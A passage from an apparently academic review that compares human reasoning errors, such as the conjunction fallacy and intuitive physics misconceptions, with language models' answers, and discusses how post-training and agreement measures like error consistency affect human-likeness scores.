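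Uncertainty can push everyone's answers in the same direction. A ball that rolls off a 5-metre ledge at 1 metre per second falls for $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds, so with $g = 10$ it lands after 1 second, 1 metre away. A viewer watching this on a screen with no indication of distance might not be able to tell how strong gravity should look, and might give equal weight to $g = 5$ and $g = 15$. The average is still 10, but the two falling times are 1.41 and 0.82 seconds, which average 1.12, so the viewer would expect the ball to land about 1.12 metres away. Everyone with the same uncertainty would overshoot by about 12%, without holding any false belief about falling.

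Smith and colleagues gave their model this kind of uncertainty, and its errors closely matched the students' (correlations of 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing). A language model with the same beliefs as these students but better measurements would systematically disagree with them. Under a score that treats every systematic human error as a misconception, the language model would lose points for having a different world model.

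Uncertainty can't explain everything, though. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely certain events were. The 60 participants in the first experiment consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, and a second experiment with 180 people extended the result. In Vicovaro's example, people thought a flying ball was more likely to be hit by another ball *and* touch the grass than to touch the grass.

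This is the *conjunction fallacy*. It is impossible for someone who simply counts outcomes in a full simulation. If the ball touches the grass in $n_A$ of $N$ runs, and is hit and touches the grass in $n_{AB}$ of them, then every run in the second group is also in the first, so

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{N} \le \frac{n_A}{N}.$$

*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes how people could reason inconsistently even if they simulate physics correctly. To save effort, they may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. Someone asked whether the first ball will touch the grass may leave out the second ball, and find that the first lands on the grass in, say, 20 runs out of 100. Asked whether the second ball will hit the first and the first will touch the grass, the same person includes both balls and finds that this happens in 50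 runs out of 100. Each simulation uses correct physics, but the two answers together break the rules of probability. Bass and colleagues report an excellent fit between this kind of model and people's judgements.

If they are right, the error comes from how people use their world model, not from what it contains. But Vicovaro points out that nobody has explained how the mind decides which objects to leave out, and that people also make mistakes about objects they could hardly ignore, such as a ball they see someone else throw. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found the effect in some new kinds of scene but not in others.

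### The Linda problem

Psychologists knew about the conjunction fallacy long before anyone looked for it in videos of balls. Tversky and Kahneman described its most famous case in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

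Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If there is a 5% chance that she is a bank teller and a 90% chance that a bank teller like her is a feminist, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. Yet 85% of 142 students chose "feminist bank teller" as more probable. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds much more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

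Someone can be right about how many bank tellers there are and how many of them are feminists, and still choose the wrong option. So this, unlike the curved path, isn't a false belief about the world. If the world model is what represents these facts, the error seems to arise when people use the model to answer. Researchers have disagreed for more than forty years about whether it is an error.

### Competence and performance

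Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker produces on a particular occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied the distinction to reasoning, arguing that standards of good reasoning rest on the considered intuitions of ordinary people, much as a grammar rests on what speakers find acceptable. On this view, an experiment could show that people make performance errors, that they haven't learned some piece of mathematics, or that the experimenter has applied the wrong standard, but it could never show that ordinary people's competence is at fault.

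On Cohen's view, a language model that never commits the conjunction fallacy would match human competence better than one that commits it as often as students do. But this view is open to Baron's objection, because Cohen takes the standard from people and then finds that they meet it. The students' errors also don't much resemble slips. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument about Linda and an incorrect one based on resemblance, and 65% found the incorrect one more convincing. People's errors on everyday reasoning problems are also fairly stable when people retake the same test. Cohen could answer that the students needed to reflect for longer, but the same answer could excuse any error.

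The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attributes the error to the question. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and the second option does make a more plausible story. Gigerenzer also argues that probability theory, on one respectable interpretation, applies only to repeated events, and so not to a single woman called Linda. Far fewer people make the error when they are told that 100 women fit the description and asked how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler that Gigerenzer often cites, the error rate fell from 91% to 22%.

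People may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still preferred the conjunction. When they asked students which statement they would bet on, so that they would judge probability and not just plausibility, 56% chose the conjunction. So wording explains a good part of the 85% but probably not all of it.

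The drop in errors from 91% to 22% matters for comparisons with machines, even though 22% of people still err. Two researchers could both report that they had tested a model on the conjunction fallacy, but if one used the original question and the other used the version about 100 women, they would be comparing the model with very different human error rates.

### What individual differences show

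*Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, reports that 121 of 150 students given the Linda problem committed the fallacy. Their average score on the SAT, the American college admission test, was 82 points lower than that of the 29 who avoided it. Students who did well on one reasoning problem also tended to do well on others. If errors were random slips, people who avoided one would be no more likely than others to avoid the next, and their general ability wouldn't matter much.

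Stanovich and West use this pattern to judge the standards as well as the people. If researchers have the wrong standard, the most able people should be no more likely than others to follow it. On the Linda problem they are more likely to, which suggests that the standard is right and the other students are in error. On some problems about background frequencies, more able students did not favour the textbook answer, so the standard there is more doubtful. The argument isn't conclusive, because people who are good at tests may be better at guessing what the tester wants.

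The results also make it harder to treat the error as one that all people share, since 29 of the 150 students got Linda right. A model that always gets it right resembles those students, at least on this question. It differs from people in general mainly because its answer never varies.

The conjunction fallacy may also not be a single error that a person or a model either has or lacks. Ludwin-Peery, in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, compared the error across social judgements, physical scenes and games of chance, and found that the sizes of people's errors were related for some clusters of problems. A model could therefore share people's error in a social judgement, such as the Linda problem, but not in a physical scene, such as one with flying balls.

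### Errors as the price of saving effort

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain many biases as a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Their *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) replaces the question of what the right answer is with the question of which way of thinking pays best once its cost is included:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \Big( \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the answer } h \text{ gives}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of using } h] \Big).$$

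Here $h$ stands for a way of reaching an answer. Suppose a person predicts which side of a line a ball will land on, and one mental simulation is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three independent simulations would be right 78.4% of the time. If a correct prediction adds 1 point and each simulation subtracts 0.05, one simulation averages 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 points and three average 0.784 − 0.15 = 0.634, so it is better to simulate once and accept more errors. If a correct prediction adds 10 points, three simulations average 7.69 and one averages 6.95.

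The person's world model is the same in both cases, but the error rate is 30% when little is at stake and 21.6% when more is. Lieder and Griffiths apply similar reasoning to *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. They may stop adjusting when further thought is no longer worth the effort. Smith and colleagues similarly explain why people simulate when catching and use a verbal rule when drawing.

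On this view, errors like these come from the limited effort people can spend rather than from their world model. A machine that could run hundreds of independent simulations with almost no effort would not make these errors, even if it had the same world model as a person. To compare the two world models fairly, a researcher would have to limit the machine to a human level of effort or give people much more time and reward.

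The account's weak point is its estimate of how much effort thinking takes. If a researcher can choose that estimate after seeing the results, nearly any mistake can be explained as the best use of limited effort. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with inferring what people want. The account is more convincing when it predicts something new, such as fewer errors when the stakes rise. It also seems to fit biases better than it fits the spiral tube. "It goes straight" is no harder to work out than "it goes on curving", so saving effort doesn't explain why so many people choose the curve.

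### Describing people without a standard

In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans object to using logic or probability theory as the standard of correct reasoning in a theory of how people think. They argue that this leads researchers to sort answers into right and wrong and to neglect how people reach either kind. When several standards compete, researchers are also tempted to defend one by pointing out that people follow it, thereby inferring what people ought to do from what they do. Elqayam and Evans accept that standards have a place in teaching and other practical work.

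This is good advice if the target is purely descriptive. A researcher would record that most people choose the second option about Linda, note the wording they were given and their reasons, and check whether a model does the same. The researcher wouldn't first have to decide whether the choice is a bias. The advice is less helpful for the ball, because there is no rival theory on which it keeps curving, and a mistake is easier to understand once we know that it is one. It also doesn't settle which behaviour to describe when someone draws one path for the ball but catches it on another, since both can be described accurately.

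### Judging machines by an idealised human

Critics have used the distinction between competence and performance to argue that language models capture only how people use language, and so can contribute little to a theory of what speakers know. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this conclusion may be premature, because carefully controlled experiments with models could help test ideas about competence.

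Millière also discusses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's warning that people often judge machines against an inflated view of human ability. When a person makes a grammatical slip or fails the Linda problem, we blame tiredness or the wording and still consider the person competent, but when a model fails, we are quicker to conclude that it never had the competence. A fair comparison would allow such excuses for both or for neither.

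The warning applies to both people and models. A researcher who attributes a person's curved path to the drawing task should be willing to attribute a model's answer of "curved" to the prompt. If researchers treat a person's accurate catching as the real human world model, they should also look for what a model can do beyond its first written answer. Otherwise they are comparing the best of a person's several performances with a model's single attempt.

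### How people correct a wrong belief

The evidence so far has concerned beliefs that people already held. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs as people formed them. They asked 64 people to play short computer games and say aloud everything they were thinking. The players got no instructions, so they had to work out both the rules and the goal. The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles for testing whether AI systems can learn in new surroundings. The researchers treated a player's world model as a list of rules, each with a condition and an effect, such as "if you click a green support, it disappears".

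In 144 completed games, researchers found 15 cases in which a player accepted a false rule, and in 11 of these the player later corrected it. One player thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white end was enough and retracted the first explanation. These mistaken rules were part of the players' world models, since the players believed them and could act on them, but most didn't last.

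The researchers analysed 119 games that AI agents had completed with the help of extra software for memory and planning. The agents accepted 593 false rules and corrected 451 of them, or 76%. People corrected 73% of theirs, although 15 cases are far too few for a precise comparison. The agents accepted about five false rules per game, while people accepted about one every ten games. This may be partly because the agents write down their conclusions as explicit claims, whereas people don't always say theirs aloud. The correction rates are probably also higher than they would be for all players, because the study left out games that people gave up on.

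People gave at least one loose description of the rules in half of their games, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player without saying how far behind. Agents did so in only 14.3% of theirs. A world model this loose may not contain an answer to a precise question. If people's knowledge of tubes is similarly loose, they make up an answer on the spot when asked to draw the exact path, as Cooke and Breedin suggested.

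The games gave players constant feedback, and someone with a false rule soon got stuck. Few people ever need to know where a ball goes after it leaves a spiral tube, so a false belief about it can last for years without causing trouble. That may be why a physics course doesn't always remove the belief, and why studying it may tell us less about how people learn than studying the mistakes they make and correct within an hour.

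## What happens to human-like errors as models improve

A language model that can't follow a question about a ball in a tube won't answer like a physicist or like someone who wrongly draws a curved path. Better training should at first make the model more accurate and more like people, because people get most everyday questions right. The three views conflict in practice only if the model then keeps getting more accurate while becoming less like people. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

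### Everyday cause and effect

Some soup is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people often answer "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan used 433 questions of this kind to compare 142 people with 46 language models. Some asked for the outcome of an event, and others gave the outcome and asked for the cause. Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 0.50.

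| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 |
| People | 0.71 |
| gemma-4-12b | 0.61 |

Gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, fitted people's answers best, although it was less accurate than people. It did well and badly on the same kinds of question as they did, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 11 categories of question, each in two forms. Within a category, the match on individual questions was only moderate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 fitted people's answers less well, which Studdiford and Lupyan attribute to the models avoiding mistakes that people often made.

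Fit may rise as models improve until they reach roughly human accuracy, and fall only after that. The five models that ranked next after gemma-4-12b in fit were among the largest open models in the test, and one of them, gemma-4-31b, was about as accurate as people. The evidence for the fall is thin because at most four of the 46 models, none of them open, were clearly more accurate than people.

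DeepSeek-R1's answers predicted people's mistakes poorly, but the length of its reasoning predicted them better. Its reasoning was longer on questions that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for the question's category and how easy it was for another model. A model's behavior can therefore help predict what people find hard even if the model doesn't make the same mistakes.

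The human errors were not just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people, and later in the session repeated the questions they had missed and asked them to explain their answers. Many repeated the mistake and defended it. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong the second time by 3.84, which would raise a 25% chance of error to 56%. There is some doubt about this figure, because it requires a comparison with questions people had first got right, and the paper describes repeating only those they had got wrong. The paper also gives the size of the group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

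Small changes in wording had large effects. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. Perhaps stew makes people think of a pot on a stove. Someone who reasoned only from where the coffee or stew was would answer both questions the same way.

To find out why models resemble people in this respect, Studdiford and Lupyan looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They made two altered versions of a question about a painting north of Ali. One replaced the painting with a mountain, which leaves the right answer unchanged, and the other replaced "north" with "south", which reverses it. They then copied each head's activity from each altered question into the original and measured how much the model's preference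 for the right answer changed. This let them separate *content-sensitive* heads, which mattered more when the object changed, from *abstraction-sensitive* heads, which mattered more when the relation changed.

Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off heads by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads from gemma-4-12b quickly weakened its match with people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened the match less than removing heads at random. The same pattern held across 15 models. They conclude that models answer as people do because they match patterns in the content of a problem, and that people probably do much the same.

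The experiment's results are less clear for errors in particular. Removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so part of the weaker match may reflect a damaged model. The drop in accuracy also suggests that the mechanisms behind the human-like mistakes produce many of the correct answers too. That would fit Studdiford and Lupyan's argument that pattern matching suits most everyday problems. They couldn't look inside GPT-5.2 to see whether it avoids the mistakes by working differently or by using similar mechanisms better.

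### Before and after post-training

GPT-5.2 and gemma-4-12b differ in size, training text and post-training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these made GPT-5.2 less like people. Binz and colleagues isolated the effect of post-training by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. They used Psych-201, their collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments.

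Each record in Psych-201 is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw real and invented words and pressed E if the word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk", then pressed R by mistake for "seaplane". A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to every possible next response. It scores well if it gave a high probability to what the person did, so a model that gave the right answer a high probability at "seaplane" scores poorly on that response.

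The researchers report that post-trained models fitted people worse, on average, than their base versions did. They measured the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The base model did better in nearly every direct comparison.

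These effects are small, since even $d$ = 0.2 counts as small by the usual rule of thumb. If the scores follow a bell curve, $d$ = 0.14 means that a random score from the base model would be higher than one from the reasoning model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The evidence that post-training reduces fit is strong because the result recurs across three model families and many sizes, but a post-trained model still predicts most responses about as well as its base model.

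In the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap for instruction-trained models grew with each generation:

| Generation | Gap between base and post-trained model ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models predicted people better in each generation, so part of the growing gap between base and post-trained models comes from the base models' improvement. A post-trained Qwen3.5 model could be further from its base model than a Qwen2 model was and still be no worse at predicting people. The table shows that newer chatbots keep less of their base models' ability to predict people, but it doesn't show that they are less human-like than older chatbots.

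One possible explanation is that post-training makes models more certain. Suppose that 60% of people draw a straight path for the ball. A base model might give "straight" a probability of 0.6, and a post-trained one 0.99. The post-trained model would score much worse whenever someone drew a curve, although both models have the same most likely answer. If this were the whole explanation, the two models' most likely answers would match people's equally often, 60% of the time in this case.

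Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of choices by counting how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Greater certainty may still explain some of the loss, but post-training must also have moved some of the models' most probable answers away from those people give.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, but the averages don't test it directly, because Psych-201 covers far more than reasoning errors. Many of its experiments concern attention, preferences or learning from rewards, and a worse fit there doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost a misconception.

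Telling a model about the participant didn't restore the fit. The researchers added an interview before the transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis. The effect on prediction ranged from $d$ = −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no larger in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing the participant's age ought to help.

More training can make a model better at predicting people if the training rewards that. Centaur was trained this way on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments that were not in its training data, its fit improved by $d$ = 0.28, twice the average loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.08 to 0.48. The loss of fit in chatbots therefore probably comes from what developers train them to do, rather than from further training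 as such.

### Where post-training improves prediction

Shapira and colleagues asked a similar question about strategic games. They had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent a message to a buyer, who decided whether to buy, over 20 rounds. In others, players bargained over money, negotiated a price, or chose whether to cooperate with a partner.

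For each type of game, the researchers checked which model in a pair made predictions that correlated better with people's decisions. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. The result held when both models received identical prompts. It also held when the prompt asked the model to predict what a human would do. In that test, which covered two types of game, the base model did better in 105 comparisons and the post-trained model in 3. The base models' advantage generally grew with model size.

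The result reversed when there was no history to learn from:

| | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
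| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first-round results for negotiation and persuasion are close enough to even that chance could explain them, but the other reversals are much clearer.

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by how closely people follow the *Nash equilibrium*, the usual standard of rational play, which is a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. In one-off games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' (0.41 against 0.28), and so closer to people's choices too. In longer games, people reward kindness, punish betrayal and build reputations, so predictions that lean towards the equilibrium go wrong. One-off games also appear in many textbooks, so post-trained models may be repeating familiar answers.

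Mathematical work that Shapira and colleagues cite describes how training on human approval could produce this lean. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability the base model gives to answer $x$, and $r(x)$ is the reward for that answer, then the ideal result of this kind of training is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the base model. Take a physics question on which the base model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4, matching what people believe. Suppose raters give the right answer a reward 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5. The right answer's weight is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.83. The model's favourite has switched from the misconception to the truth. If the raters shared the misconception, the same formula would push the probability of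 the wrong answer up to about 0.92.

The lottery result is compatible with the earlier finding by Liu, Geng and colleagues that language models overestimate how rationally people gamble, because a model that ranks people's choices correctly can have a high correlation even if it exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose that 55%, 65% and 75% of people choose the better gamble in three problems. A model that predicts 10%, 50% and 90% has a perfect correlation, although it is off by 25 percentage points on average. Another that predicts 64%, 66% and 62% is off by only about 8 points, but its correlation is −0.5. A post-trained model could therefore overestimate people's rationality and still correlate better with their choices than a base model that hardly takes account of the odds.

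Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training reduced fit in every domain, including risky choice. They scored probabilities rather than rankings, which penalises exaggeration. Their transcripts also include everything the participant did earlier in the session, so most of their predictions are more like predicting the later rounds of a game than the first. Base models may be better at picking up a person's habits from such a record, although neither study tested this directly.

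Shapira and colleagues' games are limited evidence about people, since the participants were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. The study tested only open models because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. The models also had to predict each decision without reasoning first. GPT-4o predicted people's gambles better when it reasoned step by step, so these results may understate how well a post-trained model can predict people's behavior when it reasons first.

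### When the remaining errors become more human

In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend. They started from a theory of human reasoning that predicts particular logical mistakes. According to the theory, people treat a problem as a question with several possible answers and discard some too early.

In one of its examples, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. In unpublished data that the researchers cite, 60% of people said that Mary has an ace. That doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is the true one. On this theory, the king reminds people of the first possibility, and they forget the second.

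The researchers used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted human mistake. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models couldn't recall published answers. They gave the problems to 38 models and ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. Models with higher scores tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predicted human mistakes, with a rank correlation of 0.360 ($p$ = 0.0265).

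Human errors can become a larger share of a model's errors even as their number falls. If a weak model makes 60 errors in 100 problems and 30% are human ones, it makes 18 human errors. If a stronger model makes 20 errors and 60% are human ones, it makes 12. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's score and either how often it made the human mistakes overall or how often it was correct. On average, the models got 40.6% of the problems right.

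Weak models probably make many mistakes by misreading a question or losing track of the premises. As models improve, these errors should disappear first, leaving mostly mistakes on problems designed to make a wrong answer tempting. If so, the share of errors that resemble human ones could rise without the model becoming any more like a person.

The correlation is also modest and leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Richardson and colleagues didn't test people on these problems, so the "human" errors are the theory's predictions. Reversing the order of the premises removed between 20% and 88% of a model's predicted mistakes, and premise order is known to affect people too. But a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those mistakes might have disappeared without the change of order. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may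 not continue in stronger ones.

### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* suggests that the direction of change depends on the kind of bias. The researchers asked 12 models 16 well-known questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails, and six were about preferences, such as choices between gambles.

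Better models gave more rational answers to belief questions but more human-like answers to preference questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small version of Gemini 1.5 to five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

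One of the preference questions has two parts. You receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss that could win you another $1,000. Separately, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that could lose you $1,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first case and the toss in the second. In both cases, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the toss leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Expected utility theory therefore requires the same choice both times. People who choose differently may care about gains and losses as well as the final amount, but they haven't got any fact wrong.

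A model can thus become more accurate about the world and more human in its preferences at the same time. The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so they couldn't test this.

Sixteen questions are too few to establish a general rule, and the models' training data may have included discussions of the famous ones. Two further experiments used less familiar tasks, though only with the six models that could read charts. When forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models expected trends to persist too long, as people do, while larger models were more rational. When deciding how much to invest in a stock, however, larger models were more influenced by eye-catching features of its price chart, as people are. These results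 support the division between beliefs and preferences, but the newest models in the study date from 2024.

Findings on how post-training affects individual biases also conflict. Binz and colleagues cite work in which the human-like biases of early models tended to disappear in later models that had more post-training. Shapira and colleagues cite a study in which training models to follow instructions introduced biases that the base models didn't have.

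### A physics test with unseen questions

Physics has clearer right answers than gambling, but its best-known tests have been online for years, so a model may have memorised them. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem by testing models on 21 new multiple-choice questions about relative motion that were not yet public. They compared three models with 267 first-year physics students who took the test after being taught the material.

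| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 85–86% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 73% |
| Students | 62% |

The models received each question 30 times. Each time, they had to describe the picture, explain the physics and then choose an answer, so the researchers could see where an answer went wrong. Most errors, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's, came from misreading the picture rather than from mistaken physics.

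In one question, a drone flies at right angles to a boat's course, and the task is to decide whether the drone moves faster relative to the boat than relative to the water. It always does. For example, if the boat moves at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, the drone's speed relative to the boat is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ metres per second. About 85% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got it wrong all 30 times, each time choosing the answer that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. It had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the boat's course, in which case its answer would have been correct.

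GPT-5.2 without reasoning made mistakes on 11 of the 21 questions. Its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them, which could easily happen by chance. On those four, it chose that answer at most 20% of the time. It chose its most common wrong answer more often on the other seven, where that answer differed from the students'. Turning on reasoning fixed most of its mistakes about physics but did little for several of those caused by misread pictures. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, which only about 31% of students got right, its score rose from 60% to 100%, while on the drone question it stayed close to zero.

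Tufino and colleagues also found that a model tends to repeat one wrong answer while students spread theirs over several. That contrast is less informative, because 30 answers from one model should be more alike than answers from 267 different people. The students also took the test in Italian and the models in English, and the translation could affect scores. On one question, GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 3% when the translation used "comoving" and 80% when it used "attached".

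These results differ from Richardson and colleagues', probably because the tests allow different mistakes. Richardson and colleagues wrote their problems in words and built a tempting human error into each one. Tufino and colleagues' questions depend on drawings that are easy for people to read but often hard for models. Tufino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbots took the older Force Concept Inventory and their wrong answers often matched students' misconceptions. So whether a better model's remaining errors look human depends on which of its weaknesses a test exposes.

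### Three quantities that can change separately

"Less human-like" can refer to a model's error rate, the kind of errors it makes, or how well it predicts people. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

The *error rate* is how often the model is wrong. Measuring it requires only an answer key. On the normative view, it is the most important measure. A fall in the error rate can by itself make a model's answers match people's less closely, as Studdiford and Lupyan suggest for the strongest models in their test.

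The *kind of error* is whether a model's wrong answers are the ones people give. Measuring this requires a record of which wrong answers people choose and how often. Tufino and colleagues had such a record, while Richardson and colleagues relied on a theory. The kind of error becomes harder to measure as models improve. A model that gets 97% of 21 questions right makes very few mistakes to compare with people's, and it may make none on the questions that people find hardest.

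*Prediction* is how well the model anticipates what people will do, whatever its own answer would be. Psych-201 and the repeated games come closest to measuring this, and in both, post-training usually makes a model worse at it. But the usual method is to have a model continue a transcript, so it is unclear whether the model is predicting the participant's response or giving its own. An informed model that treated "You press" as an instruction would give the right answer for "seaplane" and lose marks, even if it could have predicted the participant's mistake.

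A fairer test would give a base model and its post-trained version time to reason, and ask each for its own answer and a forecast of how people would answer. It would use a misconception whose frequency is known, such as the curved path that 51% of McCloskey's students drew for the spiral tube. The post-trained model's forecast would stay near 51% if post-training had corrected only the model's own answer, but would move towards zero if it had also removed what the base model had learned about the mistake. None of these studies has made that comparison.

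## What agreement measures do to a model that outperforms people

Most studies that compare models with people compute a single agreement score from the model's own answers, rather than asking the model to predict people's answers. The score can fall because the model is right where people are wrong, and how far it falls depends on the formula.

### Raw agreement

The simplest score is the share of items on which a model gives the most common human answer. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a comparison of human and computer vision, work out how this score relates to accuracy. Wherever most people are right, agreeing with them and being right are the same thing, so the two scores can differ only on items that most people get wrong. Let $R$ be the number of those items that the model gets right, $S$ the number on which it makes the popular mistake, and $n$ the number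 of items in the whole test. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = \frac{R - S}{n}.$$

Suppose most people are wrong on 10 items out of 100. A perfect model agrees with them on 90, and a model that makes all ten popular mistakes and no others agrees on 100. A model that avoids the popular mistakes but makes ten strange ones on items that most people get right agrees on only 80. Correcting a strange mistake therefore raises agreement, while correcting a popular one lowers it. A model that corrects its strange mistakes first and its popular ones later will become more like people and then less like them, a pattern that Studdiford and Lupyan's results suggested.

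Researchers also use "agreement" more loosely to mean the share of items that a model and a person both get right or both get wrong. This share is high for any two accurate answerers. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that two answerers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90% of items even if they never miss the same one.

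### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks use the same strategy, and they reasoned that if so, both should fail on the same images. (The reverse doesn't follow, since two different strategies can fail in the same places.)

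The score uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let $p_h$ be the person's accuracy and $p_m$ the model's. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share $p_h p_m$ of the items and both wrong on a share $(1-p_h)(1-p_m)$, so the expected agreement is

$$e = p_h p_m + (1 - p_h)(1 - p_m).$$

If $o$ is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

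This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, applied to right and wrong marks. A score of 1 means the person and the model miss exactly the same items, 0 means they share as many errors as expected by chance, and a negative score means they share fewer.

Take a person who gets 70 items right out of 100, and compare five models with that person:

| Model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | $\kappa$ |
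|---|---|---|---|
| 100% right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 70% right, errors unrelated to the person's | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 70% right, same errors as the person | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 95% right, all five errors on items the person misses | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 95% right, all five errors on items the person gets right | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.09 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that a perfect model scores 0 on error consistency whatever the person's accuracy, the same as a model whose errors are unrelated to the person's. A perfect model agrees with the person exactly when the person is right, so their rate of agreement equals the person's accuracy, which is also the agreement expected by chance. If the person is perfect too, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

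The 95% model in the fourth row makes no mistake that the person doesn't also make, yet it scores only 0.22. No model with that accuracy could do better. When the model is more accurate than the person, the highest possible score is

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2p_h(1 - p_m)}{p_h + p_m - 2p_h p_m}.$$

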